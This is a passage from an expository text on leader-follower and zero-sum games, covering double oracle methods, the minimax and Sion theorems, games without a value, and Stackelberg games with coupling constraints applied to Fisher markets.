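| 2 | A, D | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 7/3 | C | 4/3 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 11/6 | B | 5/3 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 9/5 | B, C or D | 9/5 |

Plan E never enters the program, though it ties with D in round 1 and choosing it then would also have worked. Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the answer. The upper bound is v, which is at least the true answer because the program is missing some constraints. The lower bound is her payoff against his best plan, which she can already guarantee. After round 3, she knows the answer is between 5/3 and 11/6, and she could stop there if that were close enough.

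Constraint generation requires a fast procedure, called an oracle, that finds the follower's best response without listing his columns. McMahan, Gordon and Blum used one in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that crosses a room while an opponent points hidden sensors at it. The opponent, who wants the robot's path to cost as much as possible, is the leader, and the robot is the follower. There are far too many paths to list. But once the opponent's probabilities are fixed, every square of the floor has a known average cost, and the best response is the path with the lowest total cost, which standard route-finding algorithms compute quickly.

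If the leader has too many rows as well, both players need an oracle. McMahan and colleagues call their method for this case the double oracle algorithm. It starts with one row and one column, then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game made of the rows and columns found so far, which gives a mixture for each player.
2. Find the follower's best column in the full game against the leader's mixture, and the leader's best row in the full game against the follower's mixture.
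3. Add both to the small game. If neither is new, stop.

The method must stop because the full game is finite. When it does, neither player can improve on the small game's mixtures with any row or column of the full game, so those mixtures are optimal in the full game too. In the worst case, the small game grows into the whole matrix and the method saves no work. In the four-cell game, it starts from Top and Left, adds Right, then Bottom, and ends with all four cells.

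McMahan and colleagues used a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University to compare the double oracle algorithm with a linear program for the whole game. The linear program avoids listing paths by describing the robot's movement square by square, with 16 directions from each square.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
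| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |

The gap on the two larger grids is partly due to a solver that was running out of memory on a machine with 512 megabytes. On the small grids, where the comparison is fairer, the double oracle was still 12 to 30 times faster. It did well because good mixtures in this game use few pure strategies. In one solution, four of the 32 sensor placements had 99% of the probability.

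Jain and colleagues later used this approach to solve the checkpoint game for the whole road network of Mumbai, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. The best earlier exact method could handle only the city's southern tip. Finding a best response in this game is itself a hard problem, but the algorithm can continue with any reply that beats the current mixture, so it looks for a best response only when a quick method fails. For the police, the quick method picks streets one at a time, choosing the street that would stop the most valuable attacks not yet covered.

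Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, apply the double oracle to a game between a vehicle and an opponent who can disrupt roads within a budget. Finding the vehicle's best response is a shortest-path problem. Finding the opponent's is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. They prove that solving the game is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, but they solve realistic cases within seconds to a few minutes.

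The double oracle algorithm is not guaranteed to be fast. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that it usually takes tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to write out in full, but they also construct games in which it takes far more. In one, both players name a number, and the player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. But the best reply to the numbers found so far is never more than one above the largest of them, so that largest number rises by at most one per round. If the numbers have 30 binary digits and the starting numbers are random, the algorithm needs hundreds of millions of rounds on average to reach the equilibrium, even though it is a single cell of the payoff matrix.

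Computing best responses quickly helps much more in zero-sum games than in others. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) note that fast best responses and some additional structure are enough to solve large zero-sum games efficiently, though not necessarily with the double oracle algorithm. They also construct a general-sum game in which both players can compute best responses quickly, but finding or even approximating the leader's best commitment is NP-hard. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response also gives the constraint missing from the leader's program. In a general-sum game, it identifies only the action the follower prefers, and the leader still has to find a mixture that makes him prefer an action that is good for her.

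### Large matrices

Some game matrices can be stored on a computer but are too big for a standard linear-programming solver. Algorithms for these games usually compute an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. The leader's mixture then guarantees her the best possible payoff to within ε. The algorithms access the matrix through queries. Each query takes a mixture for each player and multiplies the matrix by each mixture separately, which gives the average payoff of every row against the follower's mixture and of every column against the leader's.

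With payoffs between −1 and 1, the number of queries depends mainly on ε and hardly at all on the size of the matrix. Around 2004, Arkadi Nemirovski and Yurii Nesterov independently found methods that need about 1/ε queries. That remained the best known result for two decades, until *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) reduced the number to about 1/ε<sup>8/9</sup>. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) then reduced it to 1/ε<sup>2/3</sup>. The last column of the table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

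| Method | Queries | For ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, an older standard method | 1/ε<sup>2</sup> | 1,000,000 |
| Nemirovski; Nesterov | 1/ε | 1,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | 1/ε<sup>8/9</sup> | 464 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | 1/ε<sup>2/3</sup> | 100 |

Their algorithms replace the game with a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving far from a reference pair of mixtures. A query that makes little progress on the current easier game must have revealed something new about the matrix. The number of such queries is limited because there is a limited amount to learn about the matrix.

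The exponent 2/3 is the best possible. Kornowski and Shamir had already proved that deterministic algorithms can't beat it when the matrix is large enough, and Wu and Fang (2026), in *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games*, proved the same for randomized algorithms. They build the game around a matrix of random numbers, part of which stays random whatever queries the algorithm makes. Colombo, an AI research system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did nearly all of the work, including an audit that used the proof checker Lean.

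These results are about the number of queries, and Karmarkar and colleagues don't claim that their methods run faster on a real computer. Each query still requires a pass through the whole matrix, unless the matrix has structure that allows a shortcut. For a game with 10<sup>18</sup> routes, a best-response oracle is usually more practical.

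## Moving first compared with moving at the same time

In the four-cell game with rows (4, 0) and (1, 3), a row player who commits first gets 1. If the column player commits first instead, he can lose up to 4 in Left and up to 3 in Right, so he picks Right, and the row player answers with Bottom and gets 3. When both players make single, visible choices, the row player therefore gets 2 less by moving first than by moving second.

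The difference can be zero, but it can never favor the player who moves first. Take any row i and any column j. The smallest entry in row i is at most a<sub>ij</sub>, and the largest entry in column j is at least a<sub>ij</sub>:

min<sub>k</sub> a<sub>ik</sub> ≤ a<sub>ij</sub> ≤ max<sub>k</sub> a<sub>kj</sub>.

No row minimum can therefore exceed any column maximum. This includes the largest row minimum and the smallest column maximum:

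max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> ≤ min<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>.

The left side is the maximin value, which the row player gets when she moves first, and the right side is the minimax value, which she gets when she moves second. The same proof works for any payoff function, and for mixed strategies in place of rows and columns.

The row player's equilibrium payoff in simultaneous play lies between what she gets by moving first (the maximin value) and what she gets by moving second (the minimax value). In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies. She could switch to the row she would choose as leader, which gives her at least the maximin value whatever the column player does, so her payoff is at least that. He could switch to his safest column, which holds her to at most the minimax value, so her payoff is no higher than that. In matching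 pennies, where the loser pays the winner 1, she gets −1 if she shows her coin first, 0 on average if both show at once, and 1 if she shows second.

The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) conclude that moving first in a zero-sum game is never an advantage. White moves first in chess and usually does better, but this doesn't contradict the result, because swapping colors changes what each player can do on the board. The result compares two orders in which the players choose from the same rows and columns. For White, choosing a row means fixing a complete plan for the game, and she gains nothing by showing Black that plan in advance.

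### The minimax theorem

If the players may randomize and the first mover reveals only the probabilities, the gap closes completely. This is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. For every finite matrix A,

max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> xᵀAy = min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> xᵀAy,

where x and y range over the two players' mixed strategies. The common number is the value of the game.

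One proof starts from the leader's linear program, in which she maximizes v subject to v ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> for every column j. To find an upper limit on v, multiply the constraint for each column j by a weight y<sub>j</sub>, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1, and add up the results:

v ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> (Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> y<sub>j</sub>) ≤ max<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> y<sub>j</sub>.

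The weights are a mixed strategy for the column player, and the last expression is the most the row player can get against it. Finding the lowest such limit is a linear program too, called the dual of hers:

- minimize w
- subject to w ≥ Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> y<sub>j</sub> for every row i,
- and the y<sub>j</sub> are probabilities that add up to 1.

The dual is the program the column player would solve if he had to commit first. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, if a program has an optimal solution, its dual has one with the same value. The leader's program always has an optimal solution, so the best w equals the best v, which proves the minimax theorem.

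In the four-cell game, let q be the probability that he plays Left. Her expected payoff is 4q from Top and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from Bottom. He minimizes the larger of the two by setting them equal, which gives q = 1/2 and w = 2. She plays Top with probability 1/3, and both programs have optimal value 2.

Plotting her strategies shows why no gap can remain. Each strategy is a point whose coordinates are her payoffs against Left and against Right. Top is (4, 0), Bottom is (1, 3), and her mixtures fill the segment between them, on which the coordinates always add up to 4. To guarantee more than 2, she would need a point with both coordinates above 2, but those coordinates would add up to more than 4. The line on which the coordinates add up to 4 therefore separates her segment from the region she needs. This line weights the two coordinates equally, and those weights are the probabilities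 in his half-and-half mixture.

With n columns, the points have n coordinates, but the argument is the same. Let v be the most she can guarantee. Her points form a convex set, meaning the set contains every point between any two of its points. It doesn't overlap the region where every coordinate is above v, which is also convex. Two convex sets that don't overlap have a flat boundary between them. The boundary's weights can't be negative, because the region above v extends without limit in every upward direction. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a mixed strategy against which no row gives her more than v.

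The two players' mixtures together make it easy to check a claimed value without solving a linear program. In the card game from the previous section, the leader guarantees an expected payoff of 9/5 by playing the cards with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. If the follower uses plans B, C and D with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, his expected loss is exactly 9/5 whichever card she plays. She can get at least 9/5 and he can keep her from getting more, so the value is 9/5.

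Von Neumann's 1928 proof was quite different. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, finds that it used neither linear inequalities nor fixed-point theorems, though historians have often read them into it. Von Neumann recognized those connections only gradually, and *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* has a completely different proof. When George Dantzig, who had developed a method for solving linear programs, visited him in 1947, von Neumann lectured him on their theory and conjectured that linear programs and zero-sum games were equivalent. Conitzer notes that Dantzig proved this in 1951 except for one case, which Ilan Adler settled in 2013.

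Kjeldsen also describes a 1953 dispute over who founded game theory. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet favored Émile Borel, who had written about such games before von Neumann but had not managed to prove the minimax theorem. Fréchet thought the proof mattered little because the theorem follows easily from older results on linear inequalities. Kjeldsen answers that a result can be minor in one branch of mathematics and still start a new line of research in another.

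### What a mixed commitment costs

The row player's payoff now depends on the order of moves only if the first mover has to reveal a single row or column.

| Timing | Four-cell game | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| She commits to a row | 1 | −1 |
| She commits to probabilities | 2 | 0 |
| Both move at once | 2 | 0 |
| He commits to probabilities | 2 | 0 |
| He commits to a column | 3 | 1 |

*Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* states the minimax theorem as the fact that playing first and revealing a mixed strategy is no disadvantage. It is no advantage either, because a leader who commits to her best mixed strategy gets the value of the game, the same as she would get in any equilibrium of simultaneous play.

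The leader's best commitments are exactly her Nash strategies. To prove that every best commitment is a Nash strategy, let v be the value of the game, x a best commitment, and y a mixed strategy for the follower that limits her to at most v. Since x guarantees her at least v, she gets exactly v when they play x and y. She can't get more than v against y, and the follower can't hold her below v when she plays x, so neither can gain by switching. Therefore x and y form an equilibrium.

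For the other direction, take any equilibrium (x, y). Since y is a best response to x, her payoff is the least she can get with x. Since x is a best response to y, her payoff is also the most she can get against y, which is at least v. So x guarantees her at least v, which makes it a best commitment. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves the same equivalence between maximin and Nash strategies. Any best commitment therefore also forms an equilibrium with any of his safest mixtures, so the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium they are playing.

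The follower's reply to a commitment need not be a Nash strategy, though. Once he has seen that she plays Top a third of the time, he can play Left every time and lose 2 on average. In simultaneous play, always playing Left would not be part of an equilibrium, because she would switch to Top and get 4. He mixes half and half there to take away her reason to switch, which he doesn't need to do when she is committed to her strategy.

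The leader can publish her probabilities because the guarantee of 2 allows for the follower's best reply to them, and he could work them out from the matrix anyway. She must hide which row she draws, because a follower who saw it could answer each row separately. The same mixture would then bring her only 2/3 on average, less than the 1 she gets by openly committing to Bottom. If he sees the draw only sometimes, her best commitment depends on how often he sees it. A later section covers that case.

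### Continuous choices

A leader who picks a price or a quantity can choose from a continuous range. Maurice Sion proved in 1958 that the order of moves doesn't matter in many such games, even without any randomness. Suppose she picks x from a set X, he picks y from a set Y, and he pays her f(x, y). The maximin and minimax values are equal if

- X and Y are convex, and at least one of them is compact (bounded, with no missing endpoints, for sets of numbers),
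- for every fixed y, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x,
- for every fixed x, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y.

Quasi-concavity means that a choice between two others never gives the maximizer less than the worse of the two. Quasi-convexity means that such a choice never makes the minimizer lose more than the worse of the two. Semicontinuity allows the payoff to jump, as long as its value at the jump is the one that favors the player who is choosing. If only one of the two choice sets is compact, the player choosing from the other set may get arbitrarily close to the best result without being able to reach it.

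A matrix game with mixed strategies meets all these conditions, since both sets of mixed strategies are convex and compact and the payoff xᵀAy is linear in each player's probabilities. Von Neumann's theorem is therefore a special case of Sion's.

Under the convexity conditions, a player can choose an intermediate action instead of randomizing. Suppose the row player can plant any share of a field with crop Top and the rest with crop Bottom, while a rival who wants her harvest to be small can open a sluice any part of the way. Fully open is Left, shut is Right, and intermediate choices give weighted averages of the harvests at the extremes. If she plants a third of the field with Top and he opens the sluice halfway, the harvest is 2 whoever goes first. She can plant in full view because her choice involves no random draw that she would need to hide.

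The payoff f(x, y) = (x − y)² lacks this property. The maximizer (she) picks x and the minimizer (he) picks y, both from 0 to 1, so she wants to be far from him and he wants to be close to her. If she moves first, he copies her number and she gets 0. If he moves first, his best choice is 1/2, and she gets 1/4 by picking 0 or 1. The gap appears because averaging two good choices can hurt her. Against y = 1/2, both 0 and 1 give her 1/4, but their average gives her nothing. The gap disappears if she can choose between 0 and 1 by tossing a hidden coin, since her expected payoff is then ½y² + ½(1 − y)², which is never below 1/4. He doesn't need a coin, because the average of two numbers is always at least as good for him as a coin toss between them.

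Compactness stops the players from outbidding each other forever. Suppose she names x and he names y, each any number from 0 upward, and she receives x − y, except that neither player can lose more than 1. Whoever moves second wins 1 by naming a number larger by 1, so the maximin value is −1 and the minimax value is 1. The payoff is continuous, and a number between two others is never worse for a player than both of them, but both players' sets of numbers are unbounded. If the rules limit her numbers to 100 and leave his unlimited, he can name 101, so both values are −1, as the theorem requires when one of the sets is compact.

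*Stackelberg type dynamic zero-sum game with leader and follower* (Tanaka, 2018) uses Sion's theorem to show that the payoffs are the same whichever player leads, and that the leader-follower equilibria are equivalent to those of simultaneous play. The theorem assumes that the follower has the same options whatever the leader does, so games in which the leader's move changes those options need separate treatment. So do games with non-convex payoffs, which are common in machine learning.

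### A game without a value

In some games, the gap remains even when the random draws are hidden. In a game that Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, both players name a number from 0 to 1. The column player wins 1 if his number is above the row player's by less than 1/2. The row player wins 1 if his number is below hers, or above it by more than 1/2. If the numbers are equal, or his is exactly 1/2 higher, the payoff is 0.

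If she leads, she can draw 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Her average payoff is then at least 1/3 whatever the follower does, and no other mixture guarantees more. Let A be the probability that her number is below 1/2.

- If A is at most 1/3, he names 1. She can win only with a number below 1/2, so she gets at most 1/3.
- If A is above 1/3, he names a number just below 1/2. He beats nearly all of her numbers below 1/2 and loses to the rest, so she gets about 1 − 2A, which is less than 1/3.

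If he leads, he can draw 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which limits her expected payoff to 3/7. He can't limit her to less. Let d be the probability that he names exactly 1, and a the probability that he names a number below 1/2.

- If d is at most 4/7, she names 1 and gets 1 − d, which is at least 3/7.
- If d is above 4/7 and a is at most 1/7, she names 0 and gets at least d − a, which is more than 3/7.
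- If d is above 4/7 and a is above 1/7, she names a number just below 1/2. She wins against 1 and against nearly all his numbers below 1/2, so she gets at least about 2(a + d) − 1, which is more than 3/7.

She gets 1/3 by committing to a mixture first and 3/7 by moving second, a difference of 2/21, or about 0.095. When the players move at the same time, there is no equilibrium to compare these numbers with. If a pair of mixtures gives her u, she could gain at least 3/7 − u by switching to a good enough reply, and he could gain at least u − 1/3. These gains add up to at least 2/21, so one player can always gain 1/21 or very nearly that much.

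The game has no value because of the payoff on the boundaries, where the two numbers are equal or exactly 1/2 apart. The payoff jumps there between −1 and 1, and the payoff of 0 at the jump satisfies neither player's semicontinuity condition. The game has a value if she always wins 1 in the boundary cases, or if he always does. It also has a value if both players may name only whole hundredths, because it is then a finite matrix game.

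### A team against one adversary

The minimax theorem also requires each side to be able to average any two of its strategies. A team whose members can't share a secret coin toss can't do this. Suppose a burglar picks one of two museum doors, and it takes two guards at the same door to catch him. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they catch him a quarter of the time, whichever door he picks. They can't do better with separate draws, because if both lean toward one door, he uses the other. With a shared hidden coin that sends both to the same door, they would catch him half the time. That plan is the average of "both at the first door" and "both at the second", and separate coins can't produce it.

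If the burglar leads, he commits to probabilities that the guards see. They both go to the door he is more likely to use, so they catch him at least half the time. If he makes the doors equally likely, they need only a rule agreed in advance, such as "if in doubt, the first door". They need a shared secret only when they move first or at the same time as he does. Even his best commitment makes him twice as likely to be caught as when the guards flip separate coins, although they don't see which door he draws.

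Von Stengel and Zamir show that an adversary never profits from leading against a team whose members randomize separately, provided the team answers with its best joint reply. This follows from the maximin-minimax inequality. In any equilibrium of simultaneous play, the adversary best-responds to the team's strategies, so the team gets at most T, the most it can guarantee with separate draws. If he leads, the members can still use the strategies that guarantee T, whatever he commits to, so they get at least T. Leading can lower his payoff considerably, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies it leaves his payoff unchanged.

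### From the two auxiliary games to the value

The minimax theorem gives each player a safe way to play, but it doesn't prove that a rational player in a simultaneous game must use it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued for playing this way by comparing the game with a minorant game, in which the row player moves first, and a majorant game, in which she moves second. The original game is worth at least as much to her as the minorant game and at most as much as the majorant game. With mixed strategies, both are worth v to her, so the original must be worth v too. Since she can secure v and the column player can keep her from getting more, von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that a good way of playing is one that secures v.

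Daniel Ellsberg objected in 1956 that a guarantee is not always the best a player can expect. If the row player in the four-cell game thinks her opponent will play Left three quarters of the time, she expects 3 on average from Top and 2 from the safe mixture. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994) point out in *A Neo2-Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms about individual choice imply that a player maximizes expected utility, but not that she rates a game by its value.

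The objection does not apply to a leader whose commitment the follower sees, because he will reply to what she actually does. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* answers it for simultaneous play by extending this reasoning. The paper assumes that she expects her opponent to have accurate beliefs about whatever strategy she plays, and to respond rationally. She then expects no more than v from any strategy, so the safe one is at least as good as the others. The argument is valid, but Ellsberg's player doubts its assumption, which in effect lets the opponent see her commitment.

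Hart and colleagues fill the gap with another axiom. Replacing two columns with the same weighted average of both never makes the game worse for the row player, since it weakens her opponent's control over the result. Replacing two rows in the same way never makes it better for her. In the four-cell game, averaging the columns equally turns every cell into 2, so the original game is worth at most 2 to her. Averaging the rows with weights 1/3 and 2/3 also turns every cell into 2, so the original game is worth at least 2 to her. Hart and colleagues note that this justifies rating a game by its value but does not by itself justify playing the safe strategy.

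Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, come closer to justifying the strategy. They look for a rule that names each player's plausible actions in a game and in every smaller game formed by removing rows or columns, subject to two conditions. A player's plausible actions must all be best responses to one belief about the opponent, and they must remain plausible when implausible actions are removed. Neither condition requires either player to know that the other is rational.

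In the four-cell game, these conditions make all four actions plausible. Suppose only Top and Right were plausible. Then removing Left should leave Top plausible, but the row player prefers Bottom against Right. Any other set of plausible actions that leaves one out fails similarly. Brandl and Brandt prove that, for almost all zero-sum games, the plausible actions are exactly those that the players use with positive probability in the unique equilibrium.

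Under their result, Ellsberg's player should never use an action outside the equilibrium, but she can choose any probabilities for the others, so she can still exploit a weak opponent. In the four-cell game, she can play Top 99% of the time against someone who favors Left. If he anticipates this and plays Right, she gets 0.03 on average.

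## When the leader's move limits the follower's options

Moving first never helps in a zero-sum game if both orders of play offer the same choices. In some games, though, the leader's move limits the follower's options. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang, 2021) describes a radio user who spreads power over several channels while a jammer tries to lower the user's data rate. Some systems cap the total power on each channel. If the jammer leads by transmitting first, its power interferes with the user's signal and also reduces how much power the user is allowed to send.

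Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, define a general version. The leader picks x from a set X. The follower sees x and picks y from a set Y, but only a y that satisfies g<sub>k</sub>(x, y) ≥ 0 for every k. These conditions are called coupling constraints because they involve both players' choices. In their version the leader minimises. With the sign of the payoff f flipped, she maximises and gets

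max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y allowed after x</sub> f(x, y).

A Stackelberg equilibrium is still her best commitment together with his best response, except that he now chooses only among the allowed replies.

### A game in which leading pays

Suppose the leader receives 2 − x² − y, where x and y both lie between −1 and 1 and x + y may be at most 1. The follower wants y to be as large as possible. If x is 0 or less, he chooses y = 1 and she gets 1 − x², which is at most 1. If x is above 0, the largest y he can choose is 1 − x, and she gets 1 + x − x². This is largest at x = 1/2, where he chooses y = 1/2 and she gets 5/4.

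| Timing | x | y | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Each best-responds to the other's fixed choice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| He moves first | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When he moves first, she can choose x = 0 whatever he picks, and that is her best reply. She then gets 2 − y, so he picks y = 1. When she leads, x² rises from 0 to 1/4, which lowers her payoff by 1/4, but y falls by 1/2, which raises her payoff by 1/2.

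The leader gains only if she can't take x back. With y fixed at 1/2, she would rather return to x = 0, which would give her 3/2. A follower who expected this would choose y = 1 and limit her payoff to 1.

The middle row of the table is a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best among those the other's choice allows. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces the idea to Gérard Debreu, who introduced games with coupling constraints in 1952. These games are an awkward model of simultaneous play, because players who choose at the same time can't make sure that their choices obey a joint rule. Goktas and Greenwald therefore follow the convention of calling such a model a "pseudo-game". If the leader moves first and only the follower has to respect the limit, the model is an ordinary game again.

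A tighter limit can make the order of moves matter more. Goktas and Greenwald's example, with the sign flipped and a constant added, is the same game with x + y at most 0. The leader now gets 9/4 by moving first. If the follower moves first, he chooses y = 1, which forces her to choose x = −1 and leaves her with 0. The game has many generalized Nash equilibria, in which her payoff can be anything from 0 to 2.

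The same thing can happen in the four-cell game with rows (4, 0) and (1, 3) if a rule forbids the combination of Top and Right. If the row player leads with Top, the column player can only play Left, and she gets 4. If he moves first, he plays Right, which rules out Top, and she gets 3 from Bottom. Without the rule, she would get 1 by leading and 3 by moving second.

### Why the maximin-minimax inequality fails

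The proof that the maximin value can't exceed the minimax value compares both values with the payoff in the cell where a row and a column cross. It works only if the follower can answer that row with that column and the leader can answer that column with that row.

With a coupling constraint, the pair of choices used in the proof may not be allowed. Her best choice as leader is x = 1/2, and his best choice when he moves first is y = 1. The payoff formula gives 3/4 for this pair, but the constraint rules it out. His best allowed reply to x = 1/2 leaves her 5/4, which is more than the 3/4 maximum the proof requires.

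If a generalized Nash equilibrium exists, the inequality even turns around. Let (x, y) be one. If the leader commits to x, the follower's best allowed reply gives her the same payoff as y does, so she can get at least her equilibrium payoff by leading. By the same argument, he can hold her to at most that payoff if he leads. Goktas and Greenwald conclude that

her payoff when he leads ≤ her payoff in any generalized Nash equilibrium ≤ her payoff when she leads.

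Without such an equilibrium, leading can still be worse. In matching pennies, if the limit never binds, the game is unchanged and the player who shows a coin first loses. Tsaknakis and colleagues prove that, with linear coupling constraints, a player's payoff from leading can be smaller than, equal to or larger than her payoff from moving second.

They also consider games in which the first mover must obey the rule, by choosing only moves to which the opponent's unrestricted best reply is allowed. The old inequality then holds again, because the rule restricts only the leader. In the example, she would have to keep x at 0 or below, since he would answer with y = 1, and she would get 1 in either order. Her gain of 1/4 therefore depends on the rule limiting the second mover's reply.

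### What the follower's limit is worth

To choose x well, the leader needs to know how a small change in x affects m(x), her payoff after the follower's best allowed reply. If his options don't depend on x and his best reply is unique, then by Danskin's theorem (1966) the slope of m is the slope of f in x with his reply held fixed. In the example, that slope is −2x, which would lead her to x = 0 and a payoff of 1.

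The theorem leaves out the effect of x on the follower's limit. Each constraint in an optimisation problem has a multiplier λ, which measures how much the player who faces it would gain, per unit, from a slightly looser limit. If the limit on x + y rises a little, he raises y and lowers her payoff by the same amount, so λ is 1. When she raises x, she tightens his limit at the same rate and gains 1 per unit from this effect. The full slope of her payoff is therefore 1 − 2x, which is zero at x = 1/2. For negative x, he is already at y = 1 and a looser limit would not help him, so λ is 0 and the slope is −2x.

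In general,

∂m/∂x = ∂f/∂x − Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub> ∂g<sub>k</sub>/∂x,

with both terms evaluated at his best reply. Economists call a result of this kind an envelope theorem. Goktas and Greenwald extend it to points where m has a kink and no single slope, usually because several replies or several multipliers are optimal. Each of them gives a candidate slope, and weighted averages of the candidates are valid slopes too.

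### Computing the leader's move

Goktas and Greenwald's first algorithm repeatedly gets the follower's best reply to the current x from an oracle, computes the multipliers, and moves x a small distance in the direction given by the formula. If x leaves X, the algorithm moves it to the nearest point of X. Their second algorithm replaces the oracle with an inner loop that improves y step by step.

The multipliers change the result a great deal. In the example with a step size of 1 and a start at x = 1/8, the corrected slope makes x alternate between 1/8 and 7/8, averaging 1/2. Without the multiplier, x alternates between 1/8 and −1/8, averaging 0.

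The algorithms come with guarantees if

- f is convex in y and the constraints are concave in y,
- for every x, the follower has a reply that meets all the constraints with room to spare,
- m is concave.

The table shows how many steps they need to come within ε of an equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. "Strongly" means the function curves at least as much as some fixed parabola.

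| Extra condition | With an oracle | With an inner loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| f strongly convex in y | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| m strongly concave | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Both | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The game with the limit of 1 doesn't meet the last condition, because the slope of m jumps up from 0 to 1 at x = 0, but the slope of a concave function never increases. A leader who starts at x = −1/2 and takes small steps moves toward 0 and stalls there, with a payoff close to 1. With the limit of 0, the slope is 1 − 2x everywhere, so she reaches x = 1/2 from any starting point.

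Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, looked for a method with a single loop, in which both players adjust at once. They start by replacing the constraint with a price. The follower may choose any y from −1 to 1, and the leader chooses both x and λ ≥ 0. She receives

2 − x² − y − λ(1 − x − y),

so she pays him λ for each unit of room he leaves unused and charges him λ for each unit by which he exceeds the limit. Under their conditions, this game is worth the same to her as the original.

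Ordinary gradient steps still fail in the new game. Starting from x = y = λ = 0, y rises to 1 and then nothing changes. The limit is met exactly, so λ stays at 0, and the leader has no reason to move x. If λ is instead fixed at its correct value of 1, x does go to 1/2, but the y terms cancel, so the follower has no reason to move y from wherever it started. Goktas and Greenwald's solution uses the multiplier only for the leader's steps, while the follower improves the original payoff within his limit. The method needs about 1/ε² steps and requires knowing the correct multipliers beforehand. They prove only that a step picked at random from the run is close to optimal on average.

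### Prices as the leader's move

Both papers apply their methods to Fisher markets, where the multipliers are known. In these markets, buyers with fixed budgets divide one unit of each good. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and purchases such that every buyer makes the best use of their budget and every good with a positive price sells out.

Goktas and Greenwald show that such an equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, provided that scaling up a buyer's purchases scales up the buyer's utility in proportion. An imaginary auctioneer leads by setting the prices p<sub>j</sub>. The buyers follow as a team and choose purchases they can afford. The auctioneer wants to make

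Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub> log u<sub>i</sub>

small and the buyers want to make it large, where b<sub>i</sub> is buyer i's budget and u<sub>i</sub> is that buyer's utility. The budgets are the coupling constraints, since prices determine what the buyers can afford.

Each budget has a multiplier of 1, so the envelope formula gives a slope with respect to each good's price of 1 minus total demand for that good. The auctioneer therefore raises the price of a good when buyers want more than one unit of it and lowers the price when they want less. The economist Léon Walras proposed this process, called *tâtonnement* (French for "groping"), in the 1870s. Without the multipliers, the slope would be 1 for every good, regardless of demand.

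In the 2021 paper, Goktas and Greenwald tested both algorithms on random markets with three kinds of buyers:

- Linear buyers, who treat goods as substitutes, gave a convergence rate close to the predicted one.
- Cobb-Douglas buyers, whose utility is a product of powers of the quantities, gave much faster convergence.
- Leontief buyers, who want goods in fixed proportions, gave the slowest convergence. The theory doesn't cover them, because their utility has kinks, but prices still converged.

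They also solved 500 markets of each kind with both algorithms. The average results differed significantly for Cobb-Douglas and Leontief buyers, but not for linear ones. But with that many markets, a test can detect differences too small to matter.

### When the leader's problem is hard

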